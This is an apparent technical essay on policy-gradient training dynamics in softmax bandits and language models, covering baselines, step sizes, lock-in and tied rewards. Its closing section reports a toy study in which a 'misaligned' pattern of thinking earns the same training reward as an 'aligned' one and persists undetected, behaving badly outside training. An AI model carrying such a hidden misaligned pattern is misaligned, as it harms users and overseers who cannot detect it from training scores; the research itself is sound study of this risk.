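When all outputs earn the same reward, exact gradients leave the policy unchanged because every advantage is zero, but single-sample updates without a baseline still move it. Suppose the policy gives A 80% and B 20%, both outputs earn 1, and the learning rate is η. If the policy samples A, A's logit rises by 0.2η and B's falls by 0.2η, so the gap widens by 0.4η. If it samples B, B's logit rises by 0.8η and A's falls by 0.8η, so the gap narrows by 1.6η. The average change in the gap is 0.8 × 0.4η − 0.2 × 1.6η = 0.

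Each sample of the rare output moves the gap four times as far as a sample of the likely one, which exactly offsets the likely output being sampled more often. Only chance therefore moves the gap in either direction. A common informal explanation of collapse is that likely outputs are sampled more often and so reinforced more often, but it leaves out this difference in step size.

### When every output earns the same reward

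When the policy samples A with probability p, drawing A widens the gap by 2η(1 − p) and drawing B narrows it by 2ηp. The average change is zero for every p, so the gap is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value.

The gap is a martingale with steps no larger than 2η, and a martingale with bounded steps either converges to a finite value or keeps swinging past every level in both directions. The gap can't converge, because its steps would have to shrink to zero, and at any finite gap both possible steps are nonzero. So with enough training, A will at some point have 99.9% of the probability, later B will, and then A will again.

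These swings slow down as they widen. When A has 99%, the policy samples B only once in 100 steps, and each sample of A widens the gap by just 0.02η. The policy therefore spends a growing share of its time near one corner or the other. For small steps, the average number of steps before either output first reaches probability p, starting from 50/50, is

[ 1/(2p(1 − p)) − 2 + g²/2 ] / η²,

where g is the logit gap at p. The table sets this beside the exact-gradient times for a reward gap of 0.1, both with η = 0.1.

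| Leading output reaches | Chance alone, equal rewards | Exact gradient, Δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 600 steps | about 660 steps |
| 99% | about 5,900 steps | about 5,400 steps |
| 99.9% | about 52,000 steps | about 51,000 steps |

The columns nearly match because the step size η here equals the reward gap Δ. Close to a corner, chance alone takes about 1/(2η²(1 − p)) steps and the exact gradient takes about 1/(2ηΔ(1 − p)). Halving η quadruples the first number but only doubles the second, so with smaller steps the reward differences affect the outcome more relative to chance.

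A developer who stops training early could easily mistake one of these swings for a permanent collapse. Half of the runs that reach 99% go on to reach 99.99% before they return to 50/50. At η = 0.1, a run takes about 500,000 steps on average to reach 99.99% for the first time.

If the baseline b equals the reward R, then R − b is zero whichever output the policy samples, and no logit changes.

### How large each update is

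Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, derives the length of an update, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared logit changes:

η |R − b| √(1 − 2P + C).

P is the probability of the sampled output. C is the sum of the squared probabilities of all outputs, which is also the chance that two independent samples are the same. With a reward of 1 and no baseline, the lengths for two outputs are:

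| Policy (A/B) | C | Length if the policy samples A | Length if the policy samples B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.50 | 0.71η | 0.71η |
| 80/20 | 0.68 | 0.28η | 1.13η |
| 99/1 | 0.98 | 0.014η | 1.40η |

Near a corner, sampling the usual output changes almost nothing, because its log-probability is already close to its maximum of zero. Sampling a rare output gives an update of nearly the largest possible length, √2 η, but this seldom happens. The average squared update length over the policy's own samples is η²(1 − C), which also goes to zero at the corner.

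Li describes this as self-regulation that promotes stability. But the formula depends only on the probabilities and on |R − b|, so updates shrink just as much when the policy has concentrated on the wrong output. *Analysis of an Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (Garg, 2021) studies policies in this position because they started badly or because the rewards changed after training had converged. The usual estimators need many updates to move such a policy away from the wrong output. Garg proposes a different estimator that uses noise in the rewards and errors in the baseline to escape it.

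### Linear reward-inaction: a rule that locks in

Linear reward-inaction, an older rule from the study of learning automata, updates the probability p directly instead of a logit. A rewarded sample of A moves p to p + ρ(1 − p), and a rewarded sample of B moves p to p − ρp, where ρ is a step size between 0 and 1. If the reward is zero, p doesn't change, hence "inaction".

Williams showed that the two-action version is a REINFORCE algorithm. Its adjustable parameter is p, its baseline is zero, and its step size is ρp(1 − p) instead of a constant. That factor cancels the denominator of the gradient of log π, which leaves

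change in p = ρ R (y − p),

with y = 1 if the policy sampled A and y = 0 if it sampled B. A policy with a single logit for A would add the same kind of term, R(y − p) times a step size, to the logit.

This difference determines whether the policy can lock in. Suppose again that both outputs always earn 1, with p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.1. Sampling A moves p to 0.82 and sampling B moves it to 0.72, so the average is still 0.8. Now the probability is the martingale, and since it can't leave the range from 0 to 1, it has to settle, which it can do only at 0 or 1. Because its average stays at 0.8, 80% of runs end on A for good and 20% end on B.

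When one output is better, the average update always moves the policy toward it, but Williams notes that linear reward-inaction always has some chance of ending on the worse output. He compares it to a random walk between two absorbing barriers, which can hit the wrong barrier even if every step is biased toward the right one. *Adaptive Learning with Artificial Barriers Yielding Nash Equilibria in General Games* adds artificial barriers to the rule so that the policy no longer gets absorbed in games whose solution is a mixture of actions.

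Whether the policy can keep sampling one output forever depends on how fast the other output's probability falls during an unbroken run of the first. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) puts the boundary at 1/t, where t is the length of the run. If the probability falls clearly faster than 1/t, the run has a positive chance of never ending. If it falls no faster than 1/t, the policy is certain to sample the other output eventually.

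Under linear reward-inaction, the policy can sample A forever, because each rewarded sample of A multiplies B's probability by 1 − ρ. In the example, there is a 12% chance that the policy samples A at every step. With ordinary REINFORCE on logits, reward 1 and no baseline, B's probability after t consecutive samples of A is about 1/(2ηt). This decreases slowly enough that the policy always samples B eventually, though the run of A can be very long.

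### Baselines and reward offsets

Subtracting a baseline b is the same as adding a constant c = −b to every reward. This adds cη∇log π(y) to each update. The added term averages to zero because Σ π(y)∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = 0, since the probabilities always sum to 1. But in an individual run, it adds the equal-reward walk, scaled by c, to what the policy learns from real differences in reward.

Suppose A earns 1, B earns 0 and the policy is at 80/20. The baseline then affects the logit gap as follows:

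| Baseline | Change if the policy samples A | Change if the policy samples B | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −9 | +4η | −14.4η | +0.32η |
| −1 | +0.8η | −1.6η | +0.32η |
| 0 | +0.4η | 0 | +0.32η |
| 0.2 | +0.32η | +0.32η | +0.32η |
| 0.8 (average reward) | +0.08η | +1.28η | +0.32η |
| 2 | −0.4η | +3.2η | +0.32η |

Using a baseline of −9 is the same as giving A a reward of 10 and B a reward of 9 with no baseline. One sample of B then moves the policy away from A more than three times as far as one sample of A moves it toward A. This matters for reward models trained on pairwise choices, because those choices determine only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary.

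With any baseline strictly between 0 and 1, sampling either output moves the gap toward A. Williams pointed this out for two outputs with fixed rewards. The average reward always lies between the two rewards, so using it as the baseline has this effect. His gradient theorem gave no reason to prefer one baseline over another, but he reported that baselines that track recent rewards greatly sped up learning in simulations and sometimes changed the outcome.

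Another of his examples is an early case of collapse caused by sampling. The learner draws a number from a bell curve as its output, and training adjusts the curve's mean and spread. If rewards are never negative and there is no baseline, the spread can shrink to zero before the mean reaches any peak of the reward.

With three or more outputs, using the average reward as the baseline no longer guarantees that every step favors the best output. If the outputs earn 1, 0.7 and 0 and the policy's average is 0.3, sampling the second output raises its logit even though the first earns more. Noisy rewards can also cause wrong steps, since a good output sometimes scores below the baseline and has its logit lowered.

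### Low baselines and early commitment

The textbook reason for using a baseline is that it reduces the variance of the gradient estimate. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) tested whether variance explains the baseline's effect. The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so two baselines equally far above and below the minimum-variance value give equal variance. If variance were all that mattered, they should lead to similar learning.

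Their bandit had three outputs with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the starting policy chose them with probabilities of about 0.6%, 12% and 88%. They trained the policy with the natural gradient estimated from samples, which adds η(R − b)/π(a) to the sampled output's logit and leaves the other logits unchanged. With the baseline 0.5 below the minimum-variance value, policies quickly became deterministic, and some of the 15 runs ended on the output worth 0.7. Every run reached the best output when the baseline was 0.5 above the minimum-variance value. Every run also did so with the average reward as the baseline, though more slowly.

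A low baseline makes R − b positive for most samples, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat the outputs it just sampled. Chung and colleagues call this behavior committal. A high baseline makes R − b negative more often, which pushes the policy away from the outputs it just sampled and keeps its entropy higher for longer.

Even the minimum-variance baseline sometimes led to the wrong output. This baseline can fall below 0.7, the reward for the second-best output, and sampling that output then reinforces it. The paper proves that this failure has positive probability in its three-output bandit, and that a baseline between 0.7 and 1 leads to the best output with probability 1, despite its higher variance. A simpler test used two outputs worth 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, with 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The policy ended on the worse output in 5%, 14% and 22% of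 the runs, from the smallest step size to the largest.

These lock-in results are for the natural gradient. Its update divides by π(a), so an unbroken run on one output adds at least a fixed amount to that output's logit at every step, and the other probabilities shrink exponentially, as they do under linear reward-inaction. Williams believed that an ordinary two-output unit with always-positive rewards and no baseline could also end on the worse output. For the softmax policy with two outputs, Chung and colleagues prove that the ordinary gradient converges in probability to the better one with any baseline. But their experiments show that the policy can stay near the worse output for a long time. In one set of 40 runs per baseline, all starting from equal probabilities, every run reached the best output by the end of training except some with the low baseline.

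A higher baseline isn't always better. Chung and colleagues also trained agents to cross a grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1. With the natural gradient, low baselines made entropy fall faster and left some agents stuck, while agents trained with high baselines earned more but did not reach the best policy. With the ordinary gradient, raising the baseline in proportion to the size of the advantages again kept entropy higher but reduced the reward.

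*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* explains why the average reward works as a baseline for the natural gradient. Without a baseline, a policy trained on positive rewards has a nonzero chance of settling permanently on a worse output, whereas with the average reward as the baseline it converges to the best output with probability 1. Variance can't account for this difference, because the variance of the gradient estimate grows without limit in both cases as the policy becomes deterministic.

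An output's advantage shrinks as the policy concentrates on it, as in the two-output bandit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the advantage of output a is at most 1 − π(a). Each further sample of a therefore adds less to its logit. During an unbroken run of a, the probability of the other outputs falls no faster than 1/t, which is just slow enough to guarantee that the policy will sample them again.

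The guaranteed result can take a very long time to reach. In a simulation from the paper with 20 outputs, the best output had an average reward of 0.97 and the second best 0.95. Rewards were very noisy, and the best output's reward was either −2.03 or 3.97 with equal probability. The policy started with 88% probability on the second-best output and stayed near it for about 8 million steps before moving to the best one. The theory also assumes that the policy's exact average reward is known. In practice, algorithms such as GRPO have to estimate it.

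### Sampling noise and entropy in language models

The equal-reward walk also occurs in language models. If every response earns 1, REINFORCE trains a model to imitate its own samples. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, call this iterative self-distillation and prove that the model's parameters then form a martingale, like the logit gap in the bandit. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, this way on the GSM8K mathematics problems, with equal rewards, plain gradient steps and no KL penalty. Entropy rose on some steps but fell over the course of training.

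Huang and colleagues then gave every response a reward of −1, which punishes likely responses most often. In the 80/20 bandit, this reward narrows the gap by 0.4η four times out of five and widens it by 1.6η the rest of the time, so the average change is again zero. In the language model, most changes in entropy were likewise upward, but the occasional falls were large, and entropy again declined over the long run.

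Two comparisons help identify the cause. In supervised fine-tuning on samples from a frozen copy of the model, the updates are noisy but the target stays fixed. In on-policy distillation from an identical frozen teacher, the model generates its own samples, but every batch's update is zero at the start. Huang and colleagues conclude that the decline requires both noisy updates and a model that keeps training on its own changing output. They call this process variance accumulation.

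Their theorem says that a step lowers expected entropy if entropy is concave in the parameters along every possible update, so that equal moves in opposite directions lose more entropy than they gain. In the two-output bandit, this holds only while A's probability is between about 18% and 82%. A small step from 50/50 lowers expected entropy by about 0.125η², but one from 90/10 raises it by about 0.012η², so noise doesn't always reduce entropy. Expected entropy still goes to zero in the long run, because the policy spends more and more of its time near the corners. It is unknown whether a large network satisfies the concavity condition.

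When the theorem applies, the guaranteed drop in entropy per step is proportional to η² divided by the batch size. Smaller steps and larger batches should therefore slow the loss, even if the rewards stay the same.

Huang and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning with real rewards. Runs that subtracted an estimate of the average reward lost less entropy than runs that didn't, while reaching similar rewards on the training problems. They found the same with SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a smaller model, over 1,200 steps on GSM8K. They attribute the difference to lower variance.

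This is weaker evidence than the equal-reward experiments. The published settings list a single random seed, so chance could account for part of the difference between runs. Subtracting a baseline also turns some positive updates into negative ones, in addition to reducing variance. Bandit experiments by Chung and colleagues show that this can change how quickly a policy commits to one action, even when the variance is the same. Training a language model with two baselines of equal variance, one high and one low, would separate the effect of these sign changes from the effect of variance.

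## Step size: whether the policy settles on the right output, and when

When all outputs earn the same reward, the policy never settles, because sampling noise keeps moving nearly all its probability from one output to another. When rewards differ and no two are tied, ordinary REINFORCE with any constant step size eventually concentrates the policy on the best output. But this can take longer than any training budget, and until then the policy may keep nearly all its probability on a worse output.

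### Convergence at any constant step size

*Small steps no more* proves this for a softmax bandit with finitely many outputs, bounded and possibly noisy rewards, no baseline, and no two outputs with the same mean reward. The probability of the best output converges to 1 almost surely, which means the runs where this fails have a combined probability of zero. The result holds for any finite starting logits.

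Earlier theorems needed small steps. In *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proved convergence for a constant step size below a limit proportional to Δ²/K^(3/2), where Δ is the gap between the two best outputs. This already improved on the standard analysis, which requires the step size to shrink over time because it assumes that the noise doesn't fade. Sampled updates in fact shrink as the policy becomes nearly deterministic, and Mei and colleagues showed that the noise fades quickly enough for a small constant step to keep making progress on average.

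That argument compares progress with noise at each step. It fails for large steps because they can lower the expected reward on average. *Small steps no more* instead looks at how often the policy draws each output over an infinitely long run.

### Why the policy never samples one output forever

The proof uses a version of the Borel–Cantelli lemma from probability theory. Under this lemma, the policy draws an output only finitely often if the output's probability summed over all training steps is finite, and infinitely often if the sum is infinite.

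Suppose the policy draws only B after some step. Then the probability of any other output, summed over all steps, is finite. The policy draws that output only finitely many times, and at every other step the output's logit moves by η times its probability times the reward. These moves therefore also have a finite total, so the logit stays bounded.

B's logit moves by η(1 − π(B))R whenever the policy draws B. The factor 1 − π(B) is the combined probability of the other outputs, and its sum over all steps is finite as well, so B's logit also stays bounded. But if every logit is bounded, each output's probability stays above a positive constant, and the sum of that probability over infinitely many steps is infinite. The policy would then draw every output infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption. The step size only multiplies finite sums, so increasing it doesn't change the conclusion.

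This doesn't yet rule out a policy that alternates forever between two bad outputs. Suppose the policy draws the best output, A, only finitely often, and let C be the worst output that it draws infinitely often. The policy also keeps drawing something better than C, so its average reward eventually stays above C's, and C's advantage is negative. Over many steps, the accumulated noise in a logit grows more slowly than the accumulated average change, so C's logit can't rise without limit. A's logit can't fall without limit, because A's total probability is finite. Therefore π(C)/π(A) stays below some finite number M. C's total probability is then at most M times A's, so it is finite, which contradicts the assumption that the policy draws C infinitely often. The policy must therefore draw A infinitely often.

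Once that is established, the same kind of comparison eliminates the worse outputs one at a time, starting with the worst. This argument needs a strict ranking of the outputs, so the theorem excludes ties.

### The committal rate

Other update rules can fail this test. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, measure how strongly a rule reacts to an unbroken run of one output. Suppose the learner draws output a at every step, and let π_t(a) be its probability after t steps. The committal rate is the largest exponent α for which

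t^α (1 − π_t(a))

stays bounded as t grows (strictly, the supremum of such exponents). If the combined probability of the other outputs falls like 1/t, the committal rate is 1. If it falls exponentially, the rate is infinite, and if it doesn't approach zero, the rate is 0.

Mei and colleagues prove that a rule can converge to the best output with probability 1 only if its committal rate is at most 1 on every worse output. Ordinary REINFORCE with positive rewards has a committal rate of exactly 1. The natural policy gradient has an infinite committal rate, so without a baseline it can settle permanently on any output.

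The normalised policy gradient, which divides each update by its own length, also has an infinite committal rate. Suppose two outputs have fixed positive rewards and the policy starts at 50/50. Drawing A raises A's logit relative to B's by √2 η, and drawing B lowers it by the same amount. The size of the reward cancels in the division, so the update doesn't depend on which output earns more. Half of all runs therefore settle permanently on B, even if A earns 1 and B earns 0.01. With η = 1, about 37% of runs draw B at every step.

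With exact gradients, the normalised method converges exponentially fast, like the natural gradient. Mei and colleagues prove that when the learner has to sample, there is a trade-off between speed and certainty of reaching the best output. If a rule has the same committal rate on the best output and on at least one worse output, and drawing the best output doesn't make that output less likely, then the rule can't both converge to the best output with probability 1 and have some chance of converging to a single output faster than 1/t. A baseline between the two highest rewards avoids the trade-off, but choosing it requires knowing roughly what those rewards are.

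A low committal rate doesn't guarantee that the policy settles on the right output, since a rule that never changes the policy has a rate of 0. A high rate is tolerable if the developer can do several independent runs and keep the best one. If each run has a 50% chance of ending on the worse output, the chance that ten runs all do so is about 1 in 1,000.

Mei and colleagues suggest that the trade-off explains why PPO users need to try several random seeds. This is plausible, but the link is indirect, because their analysis assumes noise-free rewards and PPO is only loosely a natural-gradient method. A more immediate concern for language models is that developers usually train them with Adam, which divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. This restores part of the normalisation, so a convergence theorem for plain gradient steps doesn't cover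 training with Adam.

### How long "eventually" can be

*Small steps no more* also tests its theorem on a bandit with four outputs, whose mean rewards are 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4. The reward noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and all outputs start equally likely. The earlier theorem would have required a step size below about 0.00007. The experiment uses step sizes of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, with ten random seeds for each and a million steps per run.

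At step sizes 1 and 10, every run quickly approached the best output. At 100, one run in ten was still stuck near a worse output after a million steps, and another recovered after a long period with almost no progress. At 1,000, three in ten were still stuck after a million steps.

The paper leaves open why large steps cause longer delays. Much of the answer in this bandit lies in the first few draws. Suppose the policy first draws the second-best output and receives its average reward, 0.05. The output's logit then moves ahead of the other three by 0.05η:

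| Step size | Lead in logits after one draw | Probability of the second-best output | Runs stuck after a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 26% | 0 of 10 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 35% | 0 of 10 |
| 100 | 5 | 98% | 1 of 10 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 100% minus about 6 × 10⁻²⁰% | 3 of 10 |

At step size 1,000, a single draw leaves the other three outputs with a combined probability of about 6 × 10⁻²². The policy would need more than 10²¹ steps, on average, to draw any of them. Later negative rewards for the second-best output hardly help, because each update to its logit contains the factor 1 − π, which is close to zero. The theorem still holds because the expected wait is finite, but no training run will last that long.

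Large steps do have an advantage once the policy has found the right output. After a million steps, the successful runs had a shortfall in expected reward of about e⁻¹⁴ (roughly one in a million) at step size 1, and around e⁻²⁰⁰ at step size 1,000. In both cases, the policy has collapsed to writing one output practically every time.

### Regret, and the threshold for two outputs

Bandit researchers compare step sizes over a finite run by their regret, the total reward lost relative to always choosing the best output. If the policy stays on an output that is worse by Δ, the regret after n steps is nΔ. A good algorithm's expected regret grows only like log n.

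Expected regret can grow much faster than log n even when almost every run converges, because it is an average over runs and a small share of runs with very long delays can dominate it.

For two outputs, the dividing line is simple. Baudry, Johnson and colleagues showed in 2025, as Lattimore reports, that logarithmic regret requires a step size of at most about Δ, and that it can fail above Δ. Lattimore's continuous-time version of the bandit, in which rewards have noise with a standard deviation of 1, shows where this threshold comes from. Let p be the probability of the better output. The odds of the worse output, (1 − p)/p, then change on average at the rate

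2η(η − Δ)(1 − p)².

The term with Δ comes from the difference in reward, which lowers the odds of the worse output. The term with η² comes from noise, which raises the odds on average because they depend exponentially on the logit gap. A random move toward the worse output adds more to the odds than an equal move away from it removes. On average, the odds fall when η is below Δ and rise when η is above Δ.

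With Δ = 0.1 and η = 0.05, Lattimore's upper bound on the expected regret over a million steps is about 116. A policy that always wrote the worse output would have a regret of 100,000.

*Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (Fabbricatore and Palyulin, 2022) describes the step size as a kind of temperature. The paper studies the natural gradient, but the comparison also fits here because larger steps increase the noise relative to the progress.

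### How a policy picks a winner at random

With more than two outputs, a step size well below Δ can still fail. Lattimore proves this with a bandit in which output A is the best, B is worse by a small Δ, and the many others are worse by 1. All outputs start equally likely, and only the rewards of A and B are noisy.

At the start, the bad outputs keep the average reward low, so the logits of A and B both rise. As with exact gradients, the logit of the more likely one rises faster, so a small lead grows.

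Let S be the sum of the two good outputs' logits. It starts at zero and rises steadily while the bad outputs lose probability. Lattimore approximates A's lead over B, as long as it is small, by a bell curve with

mean 2Δ(e^(S/2) − 1) and variance η(e^S − 1).

The mean of A's lead comes from its higher reward, and the variance comes from noisy rewards. As S grows, the mean approaches 2Δe^(S/2) and the standard deviation approaches √η e^(S/2). Their ratio therefore approaches the constant 2Δ/√η, so training longer doesn't make the effect of A's higher reward stand out more from the noise. If η is much larger than 4Δ², noise determines which output leads.

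For Δ = 0.002, the approximation gives these chances that the worse output, B, takes the lead:

| Step size | In terms of Δ | Chance that B leads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | Δ | 46% |
| 0.0001 | 25Δ² | 34% |
| 0.000016 | 4Δ² | 16% |
| 0.000004 | Δ² | 2% |

At η = Δ, which is about the limit for two outputs, the choice between A and B is close to a coin flip.

When S reaches about log(1/η), the lead is about 1 logit, which is no longer small. After that, nearly all further growth goes to the leading output. If B leads, A's logit stays near zero while B's keeps rising. By the time the bad outputs have negligible probability, B has almost all of it. The problem is then effectively a two-output bandit in which A starts with very little probability, and A's tiny reward advantage is too weak to reverse the result within the run.

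Lattimore's theorem makes this precise for step sizes between a constant times Δ² and a constant divided by K. With a probability that doesn't shrink as the run gets longer, A's probability stays at or below about half for all n steps, so the expected regret is at least proportional to nΔ. The number of outputs only has to be proportional to log(n/Δ). This is compatible with almost-sure convergence to A on any fixed bandit, because a longer run requires more bad outputs.

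The proof is for continuous time, but Lattimore saw the same behavior in simulations of ordinary REINFORCE steps with Δ = 0.002, using 40 runs at each of six step sizes. Repeating the simulations with only three outputs suggested that the effect needs many bad outputs. Language models meet that condition, since almost every possible text is a bad response to a given prompt.

Writing B instead of A lowers the reward by 0.002 per response, which no one would notice on a training curve. But the policy has still collapsed onto one of two almost equally good outputs, and early noise has largely decided which.

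### How small is small enough

A sufficiently small step size prevents the random choice. Lattimore proves that if η is at most Δ²/(8 log(2n²)), expected regret is at most on the order of K log(K) log(n)/η. The guarantee is of little practical use when Δ is small. For Δ = 0.002 and a million steps, η would have to be below about 0.00000002. The steps would then add up to less than 0.02 units of the training time used for exact gradients, and the policy would barely move.

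*A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) extended the upper bound to ordinary discrete steps and to bandits in which several outputs tie for best. It also notes that the tiny step size matters mainly at the beginning, and that once the best outputs are clearly ahead, the step size could increase dramatically with little risk. *Small steps no more* reaches a similar conclusion from simulations in which small steps did better early and large steps did better late. But the best outputs aren't known during training, so the learner can't detect when increasing the step size has become safe.

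In July 2026, Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, published a result that at first seems to conflict with the random-winner construction. They study the same continuous-time model and prove almost-sure convergence at any constant step size when no outputs tie. They also prove that expected regret is logarithmic if, for noise with a standard deviation of 1,

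η < 2Δ/K.

For two outputs, this gives the same threshold as before, η < Δ. For ten outputs and Δ = 0.002, it allows step sizes up to 0.0004, which is a hundred times Δ².

The two results are compatible because Jia and Ouyang's bound makes regret logarithmic eventually but allows the policy to stay on the wrong output for a very long time first. Besides the term that grows with log n, the bound contains a factor of about (1 + C)^(K − 1), where K is the number of outputs and C is larger than the ratio between the largest and smallest reward gaps. In the random-winner bandit with Δ = 0.002, C is more than 500, so the factor is above 10²⁴ with only ten outputs.

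For ordinary discrete steps, Jia and Ouyang also show that if rewards and baselines lie between 0 and 1, a step size η of at most Δ/(2K), where K is the number of outputs, is sufficient for convergence and logarithmic regret. Only the best output has to be unique. Baudry and colleagues had already shown, as Lattimore reports, that when η exceeds 3 log(3)/(K − 1), there is a bandit with a gap of at least 1/2 in which regret eventually grows at least like n^(2/3). For 1,000 outputs, that threshold is about 0.0033.

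None of these formulas gives a safe learning rate for a language model. K would be the number of possible responses, so every limit that contains it would be practically zero. The bandit's step size also multiplies changes to separate logits, whereas a language model's learning rate multiplies changes to weights that all responses share. The reason for the failure still applies to language models. While most of the probability is on bad responses, which good response gains the most depends on how likely each already is, and large or noisy updates can make the policy settle on one before the differences in reward have any effect.

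### Getting out of a wrong corner

A developer might instead accept that some runs settle on the wrong output and try to make them recover faster. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) attributes the slow recovery to the outputs even worse than the one the policy has settled on.

Suppose outputs A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and probabilities of 1%, 94% and 5%, and the learner uses the average reward, 0.861, as the baseline. When the policy draws C, C's logit falls and the other logits rise in proportion to their outputs' probabilities, so B's logit rises by 0.715η and A's by only 0.008η. Averaged over all steps, draws of C widen B's logit lead over A by 0.035η per step. Draws of A narrow the lead by about 0.0027η and draws of B widen it by about 0.0026η, so almost all of the growth in B's lead comes from the policy learning to avoid C.

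Osband's delightful policy gradient multiplies each output's contribution by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight depends on the advantage times the output's surprisal, −log π(a). Rare outputs that do better than average get a weight near 1, and rare outputs that do worse get a weight near 0. In the limiting version, the learner discards every output with a negative advantage. In the example, this removes C's contribution, and A starts to gain slightly on B. A's benefit becomes much clearer closer to the corner.

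Mei and Osband prove that the limiting version converges to the best output if the steps are small enough and the rewards are distinct, with the shortfall shrinking like 1/t. The same holds in the tabular case, where there are many situations and each has its own logits. They extend these guarantees to the version with smooth weights. Their proofs use exact gradients, so they don't cover a run in which the policy has stopped drawing the best output.

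They also bound the time until A overtakes B or the policy leaves the neighborhood of the wrong corner. The bound applies if A has at least a 1/K share of the probability outside the corner:

(4K / (Δε)) log( π(B)/π(A) ),

where ε = 1 − π(B) at the start and Δ is the reward gap between A and B. Mei and Osband describe this as logarithmic in the initial probability ratio, but ε is in the denominator. Moving B's starting probability from 99% to 99.99% makes the bound at least a hundred times longer. Deep corners remain slow to leave.

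In a three-output simulation that started with 94% probability on the second-best output, the delightful gradient's escape time grew roughly in proportion to 1/Δ as the reward gap Δ shrank from 0.5 to 0.01, while the ordinary gradient's escape time grew faster. A second experiment used a small neural network that labels images of handwritten digits. The network was first trained to give the same wrong label to every image, for between 1 and 10,000 steps, and then trained for 10,000 steps with a reward of 1 for correct labels. Longer training on the wrong label led to more errors at the end with REINFORCE, but the final error rate stayed about the same with the delightful gradient.

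The network shares its weights across all images, so the tabular proof doesn't apply to it, and Mei and Osband give an example where shared parameters make the method fail. Two situations occur equally often, and a single parameter sets the probability p of taking a certain action in both. The action earns 10 in one situation and −100 in the other, and not taking it earns 0. The best choice is never to take it. The ordinary gradient moves the parameter at the rate −45p(1 − p), which is always negative, so p goes to zero. After the learner discards negative advantages, the rate becomes

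5p(1 − p)(1 − 11p).

This is positive when p is below 1/11 and negative when p is above it, so the policy settles at p = 1/11. There it loses about 4.1 per decision on average, when it could lose nothing. The version with smooth weights stops at about p = 0.116, which is slightly worse. Here the method designed to escape wrong deterministic policies ends at a mixture with a lower average reward than the correct deterministic policy, which the ordinary gradient reaches.

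## Reward structure: ties, near misses and pass-or-fail scoring

The theorem that REINFORCE converges at any constant step size requires every output to have a different mean reward. Pass-or-fail scoring violates this condition on almost every prompt. All correct responses then have the same expected reward, but the update rule can still shift probability toward one of them.

### Two outputs tied for best

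Suppose A and B earn 1 and C earns 0. The expected reward J is the probability that the policy doesn't write C, so A and B both have an advantage of 1 − J = π(C). With exact gradients, each logit changes at a rate equal to its output's probability times its advantage. Subtracting B's rate from A's gives

d/dt log( π(A)/π(B) ) = π(C) ( π(A) − π(B) ).

If A starts out more likely than B, the right-hand side is positive and A's lead grows, although both earn the same reward.

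The growth slows down as C disappears. Late in training, when A has most of the probability, π(C) is about 1/(2t), as in the two-output bandit. The log-ratio then grows at a rate of about 1/(2t), so the ratio itself grows like the square root of t. For a policy that starts with 30% on A, 20% on B and 50% on C, the exact solution is:

| Ratio of A to B | Training time | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
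| 1.5 | 0 | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 5.6 | 56% | 28% | 16% |
| 3 | 20 | 72% | 24% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 335 | 90.7% | 9.1% | 0.17% |
| 100 | 35,900 | 99.0% | 0.99% | 0.0014% |

B gains probability at first because A and B both take it from C. After 20 units of time, the expected reward is already 0.96, and B still has a probability of 24%. Most of B's decline comes later, when there is almost no reward left to gain. A tenfold increase in the ratio then takes about a hundred times as long, so at a step size of 0.1 the policy needs roughly 359,000 steps to reach 99% on A.

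If A and B start exactly equal, they stay equal, and the policy ends at 50/50. A very small lead increases, but at first the log-ratio grows only as the cube root of t, so reaching twice a given value takes eight times as long.

Under the natural gradient, tied outputs keep their ratio, so A and B would go from 30% and 20% to 60% and 40%. The drift toward A therefore comes entirely from the extra factor π(a) in the ordinary gradient.

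### Sampling from an even start

In July 2026 the research group Geodesic published a toy model with two outputs tied for the highest reward and a third that earns less. It includes a short proof that, with exact gradients, the ratio of the likelier tied output's probability to the other's increases at every moment. The likelier output's lead grows whenever it is positive, so it can never fall to zero, which it would have to do before it could shrink. Barzdukas and colleagues had already proved the same result in a different way.

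Geodesic also simulated training from samples with RLOO, which compares the reward of each sampled output with the average reward of the others in its group. Apart from a constant factor, this is GRPO with a single update per batch and no division by the standard deviation. Every run started with the two tied outputs equally likely, but runs from the same starting policy ended with very different splits between them. The splits varied more with small groups, a high learning rate and few steps than with large groups, a low learning rate and many steps.

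Suppose that in one group the policy draws A five times, B twice and C once. The average reward is 7/8, so each sample of A or B has an advantage of 1/8 and the sample of C has −7/8. Advantages measured from the group's average always add up to zero, so each logit changes only through its own samples. In units of η/64, A's logit rises by 5, B's rises by 2 and C's falls by 7. A gains on B only because the policy happened to draw it more often, and the gain makes A more likely in the next group.

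### Features that the reward ignores

In a language model, two tied outputs can be two ways of doing the same task. Geodesic gives the example of a model that completes a coding task while happy or while distressed, where the reward depends only on the code. Motives can also tie, as in another version of the toy model, where an "aligned" and a "misaligned" pattern of thinking succeed equally often on the training task but lead to different behavior outside it. Three runs with different starting shares of the two patterns had indistinguishable success rates throughout training, but only the run that began with more of the aligned pattern behaved well outside the training task.

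Geodesic warns that these models "definitely aren't proof that we'll see these same effects in LLMs". The exact dynamics depend on the softmax bandit, and the model contains only one task. Geodesic proposes training language models with different starting shares of some harmless habit, such as calling bugs "goblins", to see how the starting share affects the final one.

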